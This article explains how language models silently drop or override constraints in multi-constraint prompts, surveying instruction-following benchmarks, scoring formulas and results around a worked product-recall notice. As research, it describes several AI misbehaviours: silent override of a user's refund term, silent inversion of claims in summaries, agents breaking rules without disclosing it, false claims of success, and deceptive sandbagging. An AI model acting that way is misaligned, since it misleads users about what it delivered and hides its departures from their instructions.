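# Silent Instruction Dropping in Multi-Constraint Prompts, and Why It Is Harder to Detect than Refusal

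## What it means to drop an instruction silently

A large language model drops an instruction silently when it fails to follow the instruction and its answer doesn't mention the failure. Many prompts contain several instructions, such as a required length, a fact to include, and a word to avoid. A model can miss one of these and still return a finished, readable answer.

Suppose that a shop has sold a desk lamp with a switch that overheats, and that it wants a notice for its customers. Its prompt sets six requirements:

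1. The notice has no more than 100 words.
2. It contains the phrase "unplug the lamp".
3. It does not contain the word "defect".
4. It has exactly three paragraphs.
5. It states that customers have 60 days to claim a refund.
6. It ends with a question.

The model returns this:

> We have found that the switch on some Marlow desk lamps can become hot after several hours of use. If you own one, please unplug it and keep it away from children until you have read the rest of this notice. You can return the lamp to any of our shops, with or without a receipt, for a full refund. If you would rather keep it, our staff will fit a new switch free while you wait. Thank you for your patience while we put this right. Would you like us to text you when your nearest shop has switches in stock?

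The notice has the three paragraphs, the required phrase and the closing question, and it avoids the forbidden word. But it is 109 words long, and it promises a refund without stating the 60-day limit. A busy shop manager might well post it unchanged, and a customer who returned the lamp on day 70 could reasonably expect a refund.

Each of the six requirements is a *constraint*, meaning that a response can meet or miss it separately from the others. A prompt that sets several constraints for a single response is a *multi-constraint prompt*. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes how, as the number of constraints grows, the model tends to skip some of them and continue with plausible text that no longer answers the request.

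The number of constraints in a prompt depends partly on how they are counted. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives a sample prompt with four constraints, one of which asks for exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. A response could have three paragraphs but too few sentences in one of them, so a stricter count would treat this as two constraints. The lamp prompt avoids the problem by asking for one thing per line, which real prompts rarely do.

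### Met or missed, reported or not

The person who set a constraint cares whether the response meets it and whether the response reports a miss. The combinations are as follows, with examples from the lamp notice.

| | The response reports no miss | The response reports a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint met** | *Compliance*: the notice ends with a question, as the shop asked. | A false alarm: the notice is short enough, but a remark below it gives the length as too great. |
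| **Constraint missed** | *Silent drop*: the notice leaves out the 60 days and contains no remark about it. *Silent override* belongs here too. | *Disclosed departure*: "This runs nine words over your limit." *Partial refusal*: "I can't confirm the refund term, so I won't state one." *Full refusal*: "I can't write safety notices." |

The table classifies each constraint separately, so one response can have several outcomes. The lamp notice has four cases of compliance and two silent drops. If the model had added a line about the length but none about the refund, the notice would have had one disclosed departure and one silent drop. The line about the length might also have reassured the manager that the model had followed the other instructions.

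In a disclosed departure, the model misses or changes a constraint and reports this, whereas in a partial refusal it openly declines that part of the task. The difference is small, and in both cases a manager learns that the constraint was not met. A false claim of success, however, counts as a silent drop. If the response had opened with "Here is your notice, in under 100 words", it would have mentioned the limit without reporting that the notice exceeds it.

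Some responses fall between the two columns. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on prompts that assigned two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller. It recorded how each response settled the conflict and, separately, whether the response stated outright that it could not fully satisfy both roles, mentioned some tension without going that far, or did not mention the conflict. For ordinary tasks, 36% of responses fell into the middle group. In the lamp example, the equivalent would be a remark that the notice is "a little on the long side". That is closer to silence than to disclosure, since the manager would still have to count the words.

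It also matters where the model admits the drop. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions) broke a rule, for example by recommending a vendor without the required certification. The agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96.0% of these trials and were silent about it in 4.0%. But an overseer may read that reasoning while a customer may not. If a model notes in its reasoning that the lamp notice is too long but delivers the notice without comment, the drop is still silent for the shop.

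*Silent override* is the kind of silent drop in which the model replaces what the user asked for with something it treats as better, safer or truer. For example, the prompt for the lamp notice gives customers 60 days, but the model might treat that as too short for a safety problem and write 90 without comment. The table has no separate cell for silent override because the two facts are the same as for any other silent drop. But it can mislead more than an omission does, because a wrong refund term doesn't leave a gap that a reader may notice, as a missing one would.

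Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied such replacements in summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other, and asked models to summarise each. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, and the model may add a separate disclaimer. They sorted failures by what appears in the output. For instance, a summary may weaken "confirmed" to "claims" or recast the source as fiction. The failures range from refusal, which they label "fully detectable", to what they call silent inversion, where the summary asserts the opposite of the source with no sign of the change.

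Their results show why counting misses is not enough. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims that contradicted the models' beliefs, one 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, an open model, silently inverted the claim 46.9% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 46.6% of cases and inverted the claim in 1.3%. Someone relying on Tulu's summaries would often have believed the opposite of what the source said, whereas Claude's refusals would have made it clear that the summary was missing.

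None of these terms implies a motive. Anyone can identify a silent drop by comparing the request with the response. The model may have lost count of its words, or it may have ignored the limit because it was inconvenient, but the notice would be 109 words long in either case. Training has a lot to do with why models don't mention a missed instruction, but the label applies whatever the cause.

Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it has published for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave. One fault it lists is helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. It treats deceptive "sandbagging" more narrowly, as intentionally giving a lower-quality response while implying that the model can do no better. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about the fact that it is not helping with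 that part. Saying only "I have left out the refund term" would meet that standard.

### How models learn to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. At that stage, a request for a notice is just text to continue, and the most likely continuation may be another request. The model learns to follow instructions in later training.

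Kutomanov traces this to two earlier models. Developers made FLAN by further training a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 kinds of task, each with a written instruction. FLAN then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types it had not seen. To make InstructGPT, developers first trained GPT-3 on demonstration answers written by people, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. People preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

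Developers still use the demonstrations and usually add *preference training*, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Some then add a stage of trial and error in which the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right. These methods make compliance more likely, but they do not give the model a checklist for the six constraints to complete before it returns the notice.

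### Verifiers and judge models

Researchers need a way to check a model's response against each constraint in the prompt. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree.

A *verifier* is a program that checks a response by fixed rules. For the lamp notice, it would count the words and paragraphs, search for "unplug the lamp" and "defect", and look for a question mark at the end. It gives the same answer every time, though a crude rule can still be wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that must end with a set phrase. If the model puts part of the phrase in bold, a simple text search fails to match it because of the added asterisks, and the program reports a miss where a person would see none.

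The refund term is harder for a program to check. A search for "60 days" would accept a notice saying that repairs take 60 days, and it would reject one that gave customers "two months from today", which a person might accept. For constraints that depend on meaning, researchers often use a *judge model*, a second language model that receives the request and the response and decides whether the response satisfies the request. It can handle paraphrase, but its verdict is also a language model's output, so the choice of judge matters. Lee and colleagues compared five candidates on 120 sample responses and chose one from a different family than the models under test, because a judge may favour responses from models in its own family.

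### IFEval and its two scores

The best-known test built on verifiers is IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in 2023. They chose 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, including word counts, required and forbidden words, numbers of paragraphs and fixed closing phrases. They added one to three of these to each simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

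They reported two main scores, which remain the standard pair. The *per-constraint rate* is the share of all constraints that the model met, counted one by one. The *whole-prompt rate* is the share of responses that met every constraint in their prompt. For *m* prompts with *k* constraints each, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then:

- per-constraint rate = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ
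- whole-prompt rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The lamp notice has the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Their sum is 4, so its per-constraint rate is 4/6, or 67%. Their product is 0, so its whole-prompt rate is 0%, as it would be with only one miss. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of IFEval's constraints and fully satisfied 76.89% of its prompts.

Later tests have kept the scheme and made it harder. *IFBench*, from 2025, has 58 kinds of constraint, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both scores for it. Vasileva went from IFEval's maximum of three constraints per prompt to twelve, and the two scores differed widely in her results. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of the constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%, but Llama met every constraint in 12.4% of prompts and Gemini did so in 39.4%. Gemini's misses were concentrated in fewer responses, while Llama's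 were spread across most of its responses. The whole-prompt rate is more useful to the shop, which needs a notice it can post.

Zhou and colleagues also computed a looser version of each score to correct for verifiers that are too strict. The program checks the response again after removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and counts a constraint as met if any version passes. This is meant to forgive openings such as "Sure, here it is". But the lamp notice has only 84 words without its last paragraph, so the loose check would pass it on length and raise its per-constraint rate to 5/6. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loose check can wrongly pass responses in this way, and they use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

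Neither score, strict or loose, records whether the response disclosed a miss. Suppose the model had added a line beneath the notice: "This is over your word limit and does not give the refund term." The shop would be much better off. But the response would then have four paragraphs and no longer end with a question, so its per-constraint rate under strict scoring would fall from 4/6 to 2/6. A one-sentence refusal would get the same score, since it is short and does not contain the word "defect". The loose check would bring the score back up, but only by deleting the disclosure. Vasileva asks models to put their answer between a pair of tags and scores only the text inside them, so a note outside the tags neither lowers nor raises the score.

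## Why meeting every instruction becomes unlikely as they add up

A model can be good at following each instruction and still seldom follow all of them at once. Suppose that it meets any single constraint with probability *p*, and that meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability that it meets all *k* constraints in a prompt is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

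P(all *k* met) = *p*ᵏ

At 95% per constraint, a model would satisfy all six requirements of the lamp prompt 74% of the time, so about one notice in four would have something wrong with it. Longer prompts do worse:

| Probability of meeting each constraint | Meets all 5 | Meets all 10 | Meets all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

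By the same formula, a model must meet each of ten constraints about 99% of the time for nine in ten of its responses to meet all of them.

If a model has a 95% chance of following each of ten instructions, independently of the others, about 40% of its responses will miss at least one. Almost four in five of those responses will miss only one, and a reader who sees nine instructions followed has little reason to suspect that the tenth was not.

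The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every constraint, that *p* does not change with the number of constraints, and that failures are independent. None of these assumptions is exactly true of real models, so it matters how inaccurate the formula is.

### Testing one to twelve constraints

Vasileva built a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure how performance changes as the number of constraints, *k*, grows. It has 36 types of constraint, ranging from avoiding a given word to writing sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. For each *k* from 1 to 12, a program draws *k* types at random, fills in details such as the number of words, shuffles the order and attaches the list to a topic such as renewable energy. The program discards combinations that no response could satisfy, such as six sentences of at least ten words each in a text of exactly 50 words.

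Vasileva used verifiers for all the scoring. She avoided judge models because a judge may itself lose track when there are many constraints, and its errors would then grow along with the ones it was supposed to measure. Fifteen models from eight families answered 4,527 prompts, which gave 369,753 checks. Of these checks, 55,645 belong to prompts she deliberately made impossible, and the results below come from the other 314,108.

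She computed the per-constraint rate and the whole-prompt rate separately for each *k*. With one constraint they are the same number. As *k* grew, the per-constraint rate, averaged over all models, closely followed this curve:

per-constraint rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint therefore cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The whole-prompt rate fell much faster:

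whole-prompt rate ≈ e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 5.7% of the prompts. With twelve, the figures were 29.2% and 1.4%. So a longer list gives the model more constraints to miss and makes it more likely to miss each one.

Harder constraints don't seem to explain why models did worse on longer lists. Vasileva measured difficulty by how often models met each constraint on its own, and found no significant difference between short and long lists. She also sorted the prompts by difficulty. With one constraint, models satisfied 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest third, but somewhere between nine and twelve constraints, both groups had fallen to about 1.5%.

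The next table gives the results for the seven models with the highest whole-prompt rates. The last column, calculated from each model's per-constraint rates, shows the number of constraints at which the model's whole-prompt rate would have fallen below 50% if *p*ᵏ held exactly.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | Per-constraint rate, 8 constraints | Number of constraints at which the whole-prompt rate falls below 50% | The same point according to *p*ᵏ |
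|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the other eight models fell below 50% at two constraints, and Kimi K2.6 was below it with only one.

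These figures partly reflect the test conditions. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), including any reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but tenth with the smaller limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the required answer tags in 27% of its responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53%, so the program scored their reasoning as if it were the answer. Leaving out the tags is a failure to follow an instruction, but not the kind the test was designed to measure. Many of the constraints also aren't ones that a shop would set. Vasileva describes twelve constraints as a stress test and suggests that real systems typically combine two to six high-level ones.

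### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. For 601 pairs of constraints, she measured how strongly success on one went with success on the other, using a coefficient that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. The average was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs fell between −0.05 and 0.05.

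The few strong links between constraints have simple causes. For example, one constraint requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word, which fixes the number of sentences, and another sets that number directly. Their coefficient is 0.501 because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

The table above gives her some support. For 12 of the 15 models, *p*ᵏ correctly predicts the number of constraints at which the whole-prompt rate fell below 50%. Most of those models fell below 50% at only two or three constraints, though, which barely tests the formula. The three best models stayed at or above 50% for more constraints than the formula predicts. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus met each one 80.2% of the time, for which the formula predicts a whole-prompt rate of 33%, but the model fully satisfied at least half of the prompts.

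The pooled figures seem to contradict independence. If models meet 40.7% of constraints when there are eight, and meet each one independently, they should fully satisfy 0.407⁸ of the prompts, or 0.08%. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher. Vasileva also found that whole-prompt rates exceeded her independence estimates, which she attributes to the base rates and not to any strategy of the models. She is right that the comparison is odd, since the excess is largest, at 26.4 percentage points, with a single constraint, when there is no second constraint for it to be correlated with.

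Averaging over unequal models accounts for part of the gap. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and Kimi K2.6 met 14.7%, an average of about 47%. Raising that average to the eighth power gives a whole-prompt rate of 0.3%. But GPT-5.5 alone should satisfy 17% of prompts and Kimi practically none, so their average should be nearly 9%. Each model's whole-prompt rate therefore has to be calculated before averaging, which gives about 1.5% across all 15 models instead of 0.08%.

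Differences in difficulty between constraints raise the whole-prompt success rate only when constraints of similar difficulty end up in the same prompts. Suppose a model meets easy constraints 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and each prompt has two constraints drawn at random from equal numbers of each. A quarter of the prompts have two easy constraints (81% success), half have one of each (9%) and a quarter have two hard ones (1%). The average is 25%, exactly the square of the 50% average rate for single constraints. If easy constraints were always paired with easy ones and hard with hard, the average would be 41%. Constraints of similar difficulty may well end up together in Vasileva's test, because with eight constraints her program rejects about 82% of the combinations it draws, and those it keeps are no longer a random sample.

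Another part of the gap comes from responses that fail as a whole. If a model answers 40% of prompts perfectly and returns nothing usable for the rest, its per-constraint and whole-prompt rates are both 40%, whether the prompts have two constraints or twelve. Several of the tested models behave somewhat like this. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a missing answer tag can make a response fail every constraint at once. Vasileva attributes the small difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two overall rates to its missing tags, not to a special ability to combine constraints.

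Such failures can easily go undetected in the average coefficient of 0.067, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of constraints, and a median barely moves if a few models have strongly linked failures. Even a weak correlation adds up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair in every model had a coefficient of 0.067, because some responses were slightly better all round than others, the expected whole-prompt rate under the standard beta-binomial model would be roughly 3% rather than 1.5%.

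So the formula is a fair guide for a single model that attempts every prompt and misses different constraints in different responses. It is too pessimistic for a model that tends to get everything right or everything wrong, and it shouldn't be applied to an average over many models. Silent drops are a bigger concern with the first kind of model, because its failures are mostly finished answers that miss one or two constraints.

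### Constraints that help or hinder one another

Other researchers have found much stronger links between constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a test with constraints closer to those of a business. Its 4,000 prompts are for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a list of 21. Programs check constraints such as sentence length and required keywords. GPT-4o mini judges those that depend on meaning, such as supporting every claim with a reason. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of two people (0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the two people).

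Some instructions in MOSAIC interfere with each other. Most of the seven models did worse at writing at a set reading level when they also had to include given keywords, with a correlation of −0.278 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.320 for Mixtral, probably because long product terms make a text harder to read. Qwen3 8B had trouble starting its response with a special marker when the response also had to be in JSON, a structured data format with its own opening characters (−0.531).

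The strongest positive correlation, 0.866, is less convincing. It was between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language in responses from a small DeepSeek model. The model met each of these constraints more than 99.8% of the time, so the correlation depends on a few failures, and the same judge model scored both constraints.

Purpura and colleagues find real conflicts where Vasileva found only one pair with a coefficient below −0.05, partly because they tested different constraints. Hers are rules about form that a program can check, and her compatibility checks remove many of the direct clashes before the prompt reaches any model. Business prompts are full of pairs like keywords and reading level, which don't contradict each other but leave less room for each other. Purpura and colleagues also report only correlations stronger than 0.2 in either direction, so their tables show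 the exceptions, while hers show an average. The average can be weak even if a few pairs clash badly, and a user whose prompt contains one of those pairs will do worse than *p*ᵏ suggests.

The number of constraints also mattered in MOSAIC, but its effect was less regular. Between 7 and 15 constraints, the share that models met rose and fell, apparently depending on which constraints the prompt contained. Beyond 15, it dropped for nearly all models. These shares are high compared with Vasileva's, partly because MOSAIC counts a response that complies only halfway as a success.

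Work on how constraints combine goes back at least to ComplexBench, a 2024 test that distinguished constraints that apply together from those that form a sequence of steps, depend on a condition or nest inside one another. Models scored lower on the more elaborate structures, which also contain more instructions. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) object in *When Instructions Multiply* that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of instructions, because the tasks also become more complex. Purpura and colleagues add that ComplexBench's analysis covers only four or five constraints at a time.

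### Planning, self-correction and retries

Asking models to plan before writing made little difference when Vasileva tested it on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that a lack of planning isn't the main problem. She compared the planning prompt with one that allowed the same amount of output but didn't ask for a plan. With each added constraint, the per-constraint rate fell to 95.2% of its previous value with planning and to 94.8% without. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with planning, since its whole-prompt rate dropped below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. The models weren't ignoring the request, as two of them wrote a plan every time and the third did so in 56% of cases.

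A larger output allowance helped, at least for DeepSeek. Without planning, it kept 87.7% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, up from 73.0%, and its whole-prompt rate fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Part of the apparent limit on following instructions therefore comes from a lack of output space.

In another test, each model had to check and revise its own answer. This raised the whole-prompt rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but left it unchanged for Claude 4.7 Opus. The model with the weakest first attempts gained the most, as one would expect if the second pass mainly fixes answers that had almost met every instruction. Vasileva cautions that the comparison is approximate because a few second attempts failed to run.

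The last remedy was to try again. If a model fully satisfies a prompt with probability *P* and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *P*)ᴺ

If *P*, the chance of meeting every constraint in one attempt, is 20%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds should be 67%. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. This raised the share of prompts with every constraint met by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 predicted by the formula.

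The formula fails because *P* is not the same for every prompt. One model might have a 20% chance of success on each prompt, so retries help a lot. Another might always succeed on one prompt in five and never on the other four, so retries don't help at all. Both average 20%. Real models fall somewhere in between, and Vasileva found that they tended to repeat the same failure on the same prompt, even though nearly all of the five attempts were different texts. A model that can't reliably count to 50 words, for example, will write a new text each time and still get the length wrong.

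This is consistent with her claim that failures are nearly independent, which concerns different constraints within one response. Missing the word count may be a poor predictor of whether the same response contains a forbidden word, but it is a good predictor of whether the next attempt will miss the word count again.

Five attempts are also less useful in practice than in the test, where a verifier picked out the successful one. The lamp shop manager would have five readable notices and no quick way to tell which, if any, was complete.

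### Why the limits range from six to thousands

Six or seven constraints may seem an implausibly low limit for a leading model, because developers routinely give models far longer lists of instructions and other researchers have published much higher limits.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts with up to 500 instructions. In the test, called IFScale, a model has to write a business report that includes every word on a given list, and each word counts as one instruction. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them.

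Kutomanov describes three patterns of decline in accuracy as the list of required words grew from 10. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain point, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early. With long lists, the errors were mainly omissions, where a required word was missing, and a report that lacks 160 of 500 required words can still read well.

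Harada and colleagues used more ordinary instructions. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and varied the number of compatible instructions on each from one to ten. They did the same for programming tasks, with up to six style rules. Their ten models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. In one set of results for the writing tasks, the whole-prompt rate was 57.4% with five instructions and 21.3% with ten. If *p* had stayed the same, the rate for ten would have been the square of the rate for five, or 33%. So *p* fell as the list grew, as it did in Vasileva's test.

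They then asked whether one could predict the whole-prompt rate *P* from the number of instructions *n* alone. They used logistic regression, which in this case fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bn*

With *a* and *b* estimated for a given model, the predictions were off by about 10%, even for combinations of instructions not used in the fitting. A fit to data from one to nine instructions predicted the rate for ten with an average error of 0.03. About 500 sample responses were enough for the writing tasks. A company could therefore estimate, without testing every combination, how often its ten-part prompt will succeed if its instructions resemble those in the sample.

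Kutomanov tested rules that are equally simple and don't affect one another. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another wherever it occurs in a meaningless text, so a program can determine the correct word at every place. From 642,430 replacements, he calculated an *instruction capacity*, the number of rules a model can handle while making a given share of the replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini, the only model he measured, this capacity was 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. It fell to 18 or 19 at the highest density of words to replace.

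He also describes a 2026 test by Eliav, in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one, regardless of how the prompt presented the rules.

The highest figures come from Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), which repeated IFScale with newer models from about May 2026. These models included all 500 words, so Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. At the extremes, models failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

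| Test | What one constraint asks for | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | One of 36 rules of form, many of which need counting | GPT-5.5 | Meets every constraint in fewer than half of prompts at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | A rule of format, length or wording | An older generation | Every constraint met in 57.4% of responses at 5 and 21.3% at 10 |
| Kutomanov | Replacing one word with another | GPT-4o mini | 95% of replacements correct at 37–38 rules |
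| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Including a word | Best of 20 in 2025 | 68% of words included at 500 |
| Arize | Including a word | GPT-5.5 | 99% of words included at 5,000 |

GPT-5.5 appears at both the top and the bottom of this table, so the difference comes mainly from how hard the constraints are, not from the model. A model can include the word "revenue" by writing it once, anywhere in the report. To write exactly 50 words, it has to keep count from the first word to the last, and any later change can make the total wrong.

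Small differences in constraint difficulty greatly change how many constraints a prompt can include before a model is more likely than not to miss at least one. Under *p*ᵏ, a model that meets each constraint 89% of the time has less than a 50% chance of meeting them all once there are six. At 99%, the chance falls below 50% at 69 constraints, and at 99.9%, at 693.

The tests also use different scores. Vasileva's limit is based on the whole-prompt rate, whereas the IFScale figures are per-constraint rates. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them. If a shop needed every item on its list, that report would be a failure, and the missing words would be much harder to spot than a missing refund date in a lamp notice.

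Arize warns that including words is a stand-in for other instructions and doesn't prove that a model will follow every kind. Its results also come from a company blog post, not a formal paper. Still, they suggest that such limits go out of date quickly, as do Vasileva's results for harder constraints. The whole-prompt rate fell below 50% at two constraints for GPT-5.2, three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and is the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests. Part of the improvement comes from fewer refusals. GPT-5.5 refused only 17% of the satisfiable prompts it failed, compared with about half for the two earlier models, so a larger share of its failures are answers that look complete.

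## Which instructions are lost first

The lamp notice avoided the word "defect" but was nine words too long. Models tend to follow a word ban but miss a length limit in this way. A model can avoid a word by choosing another wherever the banned one would fit, but a word limit or an exact word count depends on the whole response.

### One decision or constant tracking

In Vasileva's results, this difference grows as prompts get longer. When a prompt had only one constraint, her 15 models almost always wrote the required number of paragraphs, and they avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time. Across prompts of all sizes, they still avoided the word 90% of the time but got the number of paragraphs right only 40%.

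Some constraints are hard even on their own, so she compared each one with its own starting point:

retention(*k*) = success rate with *k* constraints / success rate with one constraint

She then fitted a straight line to measure how fast retention fell. Structural constraints, such as a set number of sentences, lost 7.3 percentage points of their original success rate with each added constraint. Lexical constraints, which concern particular words or letters, lost 3.6 points. Structural constraints therefore declined about twice as fast (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). At those rates, a structural constraint loses about half of its original success rate in a prompt with eight constraints, and a lexical one loses about a quarter.

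Results also vary within these categories. One lexical constraint requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. Models met it 99% of the time when it was the only constraint but 50% of the time overall, a decline much closer to that for a sentence count than for a forbidden word. The model has to track which letter comes next, so what it must track seems to matter more than whether the constraint is about words or structure.

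### Near misses

Vasileva's verifiers also gave each response a score between 0 and 1 for how close it came. A response of 48 words when the prompt asked for exactly 50 scores about 0.96, although it fails. She used this to calculate a gap for each constraint:

gap = average partial score − success rate

Suppose a model is asked for ten texts of 50 words each, and every text has 48. The average partial score is 96% and the success rate is 0%, a gap of 96 percentage points. Requiring a specific word usually produces almost no gap (2.1 points in her data), because a text either contains the word or doesn't.

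Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it throughout the response. Across the 36 constraints, success rates fell faster for those with larger gaps (ρ = −0.584; the sign is negative because a faster fall is a steeper downward slope). These failures are hard to spot by eye, since a text that is two words short looks the same as one of the right length.

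But the gap doesn't fully explain the losses. A constraint's success rate on its own predicted them almost as well (ρ = 0.566), and harder constraints declined faster. The ban on a given letter is also a clear exception. It has one of the largest gaps, at 48.6 points, and Vasileva lists it among the constraints that decline fastest, yet it kept 95% of its original success rate in prompts with eight or more constraints. In 71% of the failures she analysed, the forbidden letter appeared in the first fifth of the response, so models usually broke the rule almost immediately or not at all. The large gap probably comes from the scoring, because one forbidden letter in an otherwise compliant text lowers the partial-credit score only slightly.

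### Adding a second task

Real prompts often combine rules about form with work that has nothing to do with them. The lamp shop might ask for the notice and, in the same message, for the total cost of the replacement switches. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, measured what such an addition does to compliance. The test used 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 kinds of instruction, and programs did all the scoring. If *I* is the original prompt with its instruction, *T* is the added task and CR is the share of responses that comply, the loss is:

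Δ = CR(*I* alone) − CR(*I* + *T*)

The added tasks came from four public datasets, which Mittal ranked by how demanding they seemed. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Added task | Assumed load | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trivia question (TriviaQA) | Low | 3.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| A multiple-choice question (MMLU) | Medium | 4.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| One arithmetic problem (GSM8K) | High | 2.5 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
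| Three arithmetic problems | High | 15.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | High | 3.8 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Summarising a news article (CNN/DailyMail) | Long text | 8.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

Without an added task, the three models complied 86% to 89% of the time. Every added task lowered that rate, although several of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Harder tasks didn't reliably cause larger drops. Five arithmetic problems lowered o4-mini's compliance less than three did, but lowered DeepSeek's more.

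The kind of instruction made a bigger difference. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' rates fell by 17. None of the three got worse at avoiding forbidden words, and only DeepSeek got worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. Length limits also held up well, unlike the exact word counts in Vasileva's test, probably because a limit allows many lengths.

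Mittal compares this to prospective memory, a person's ability to remember to do something later. A ban on commas applies throughout the response, while an instruction to end with a particular phrase applies only at the end, after the model has written hundreds of words about something else.

Many of the failures have a simpler explanation. In one example, the prompt asked for a rap that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program recorded a miss because the phrase wasn't at the end of the whole response, though some users would have wanted it at the end of the rap.

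Mittal examined 187 responses in which the model completed the added task but broke an instruction it had followed without that task. By Mittal's descriptions, 169 of them fall into types of failure where the model followed the instruction in only part of the response. The model applied the instruction too narrowly rather than forgetting it, but the result can still be a silent drop. For example, one prompt required the whole response to contain no commas. DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, then used two in the arithmetic below it.

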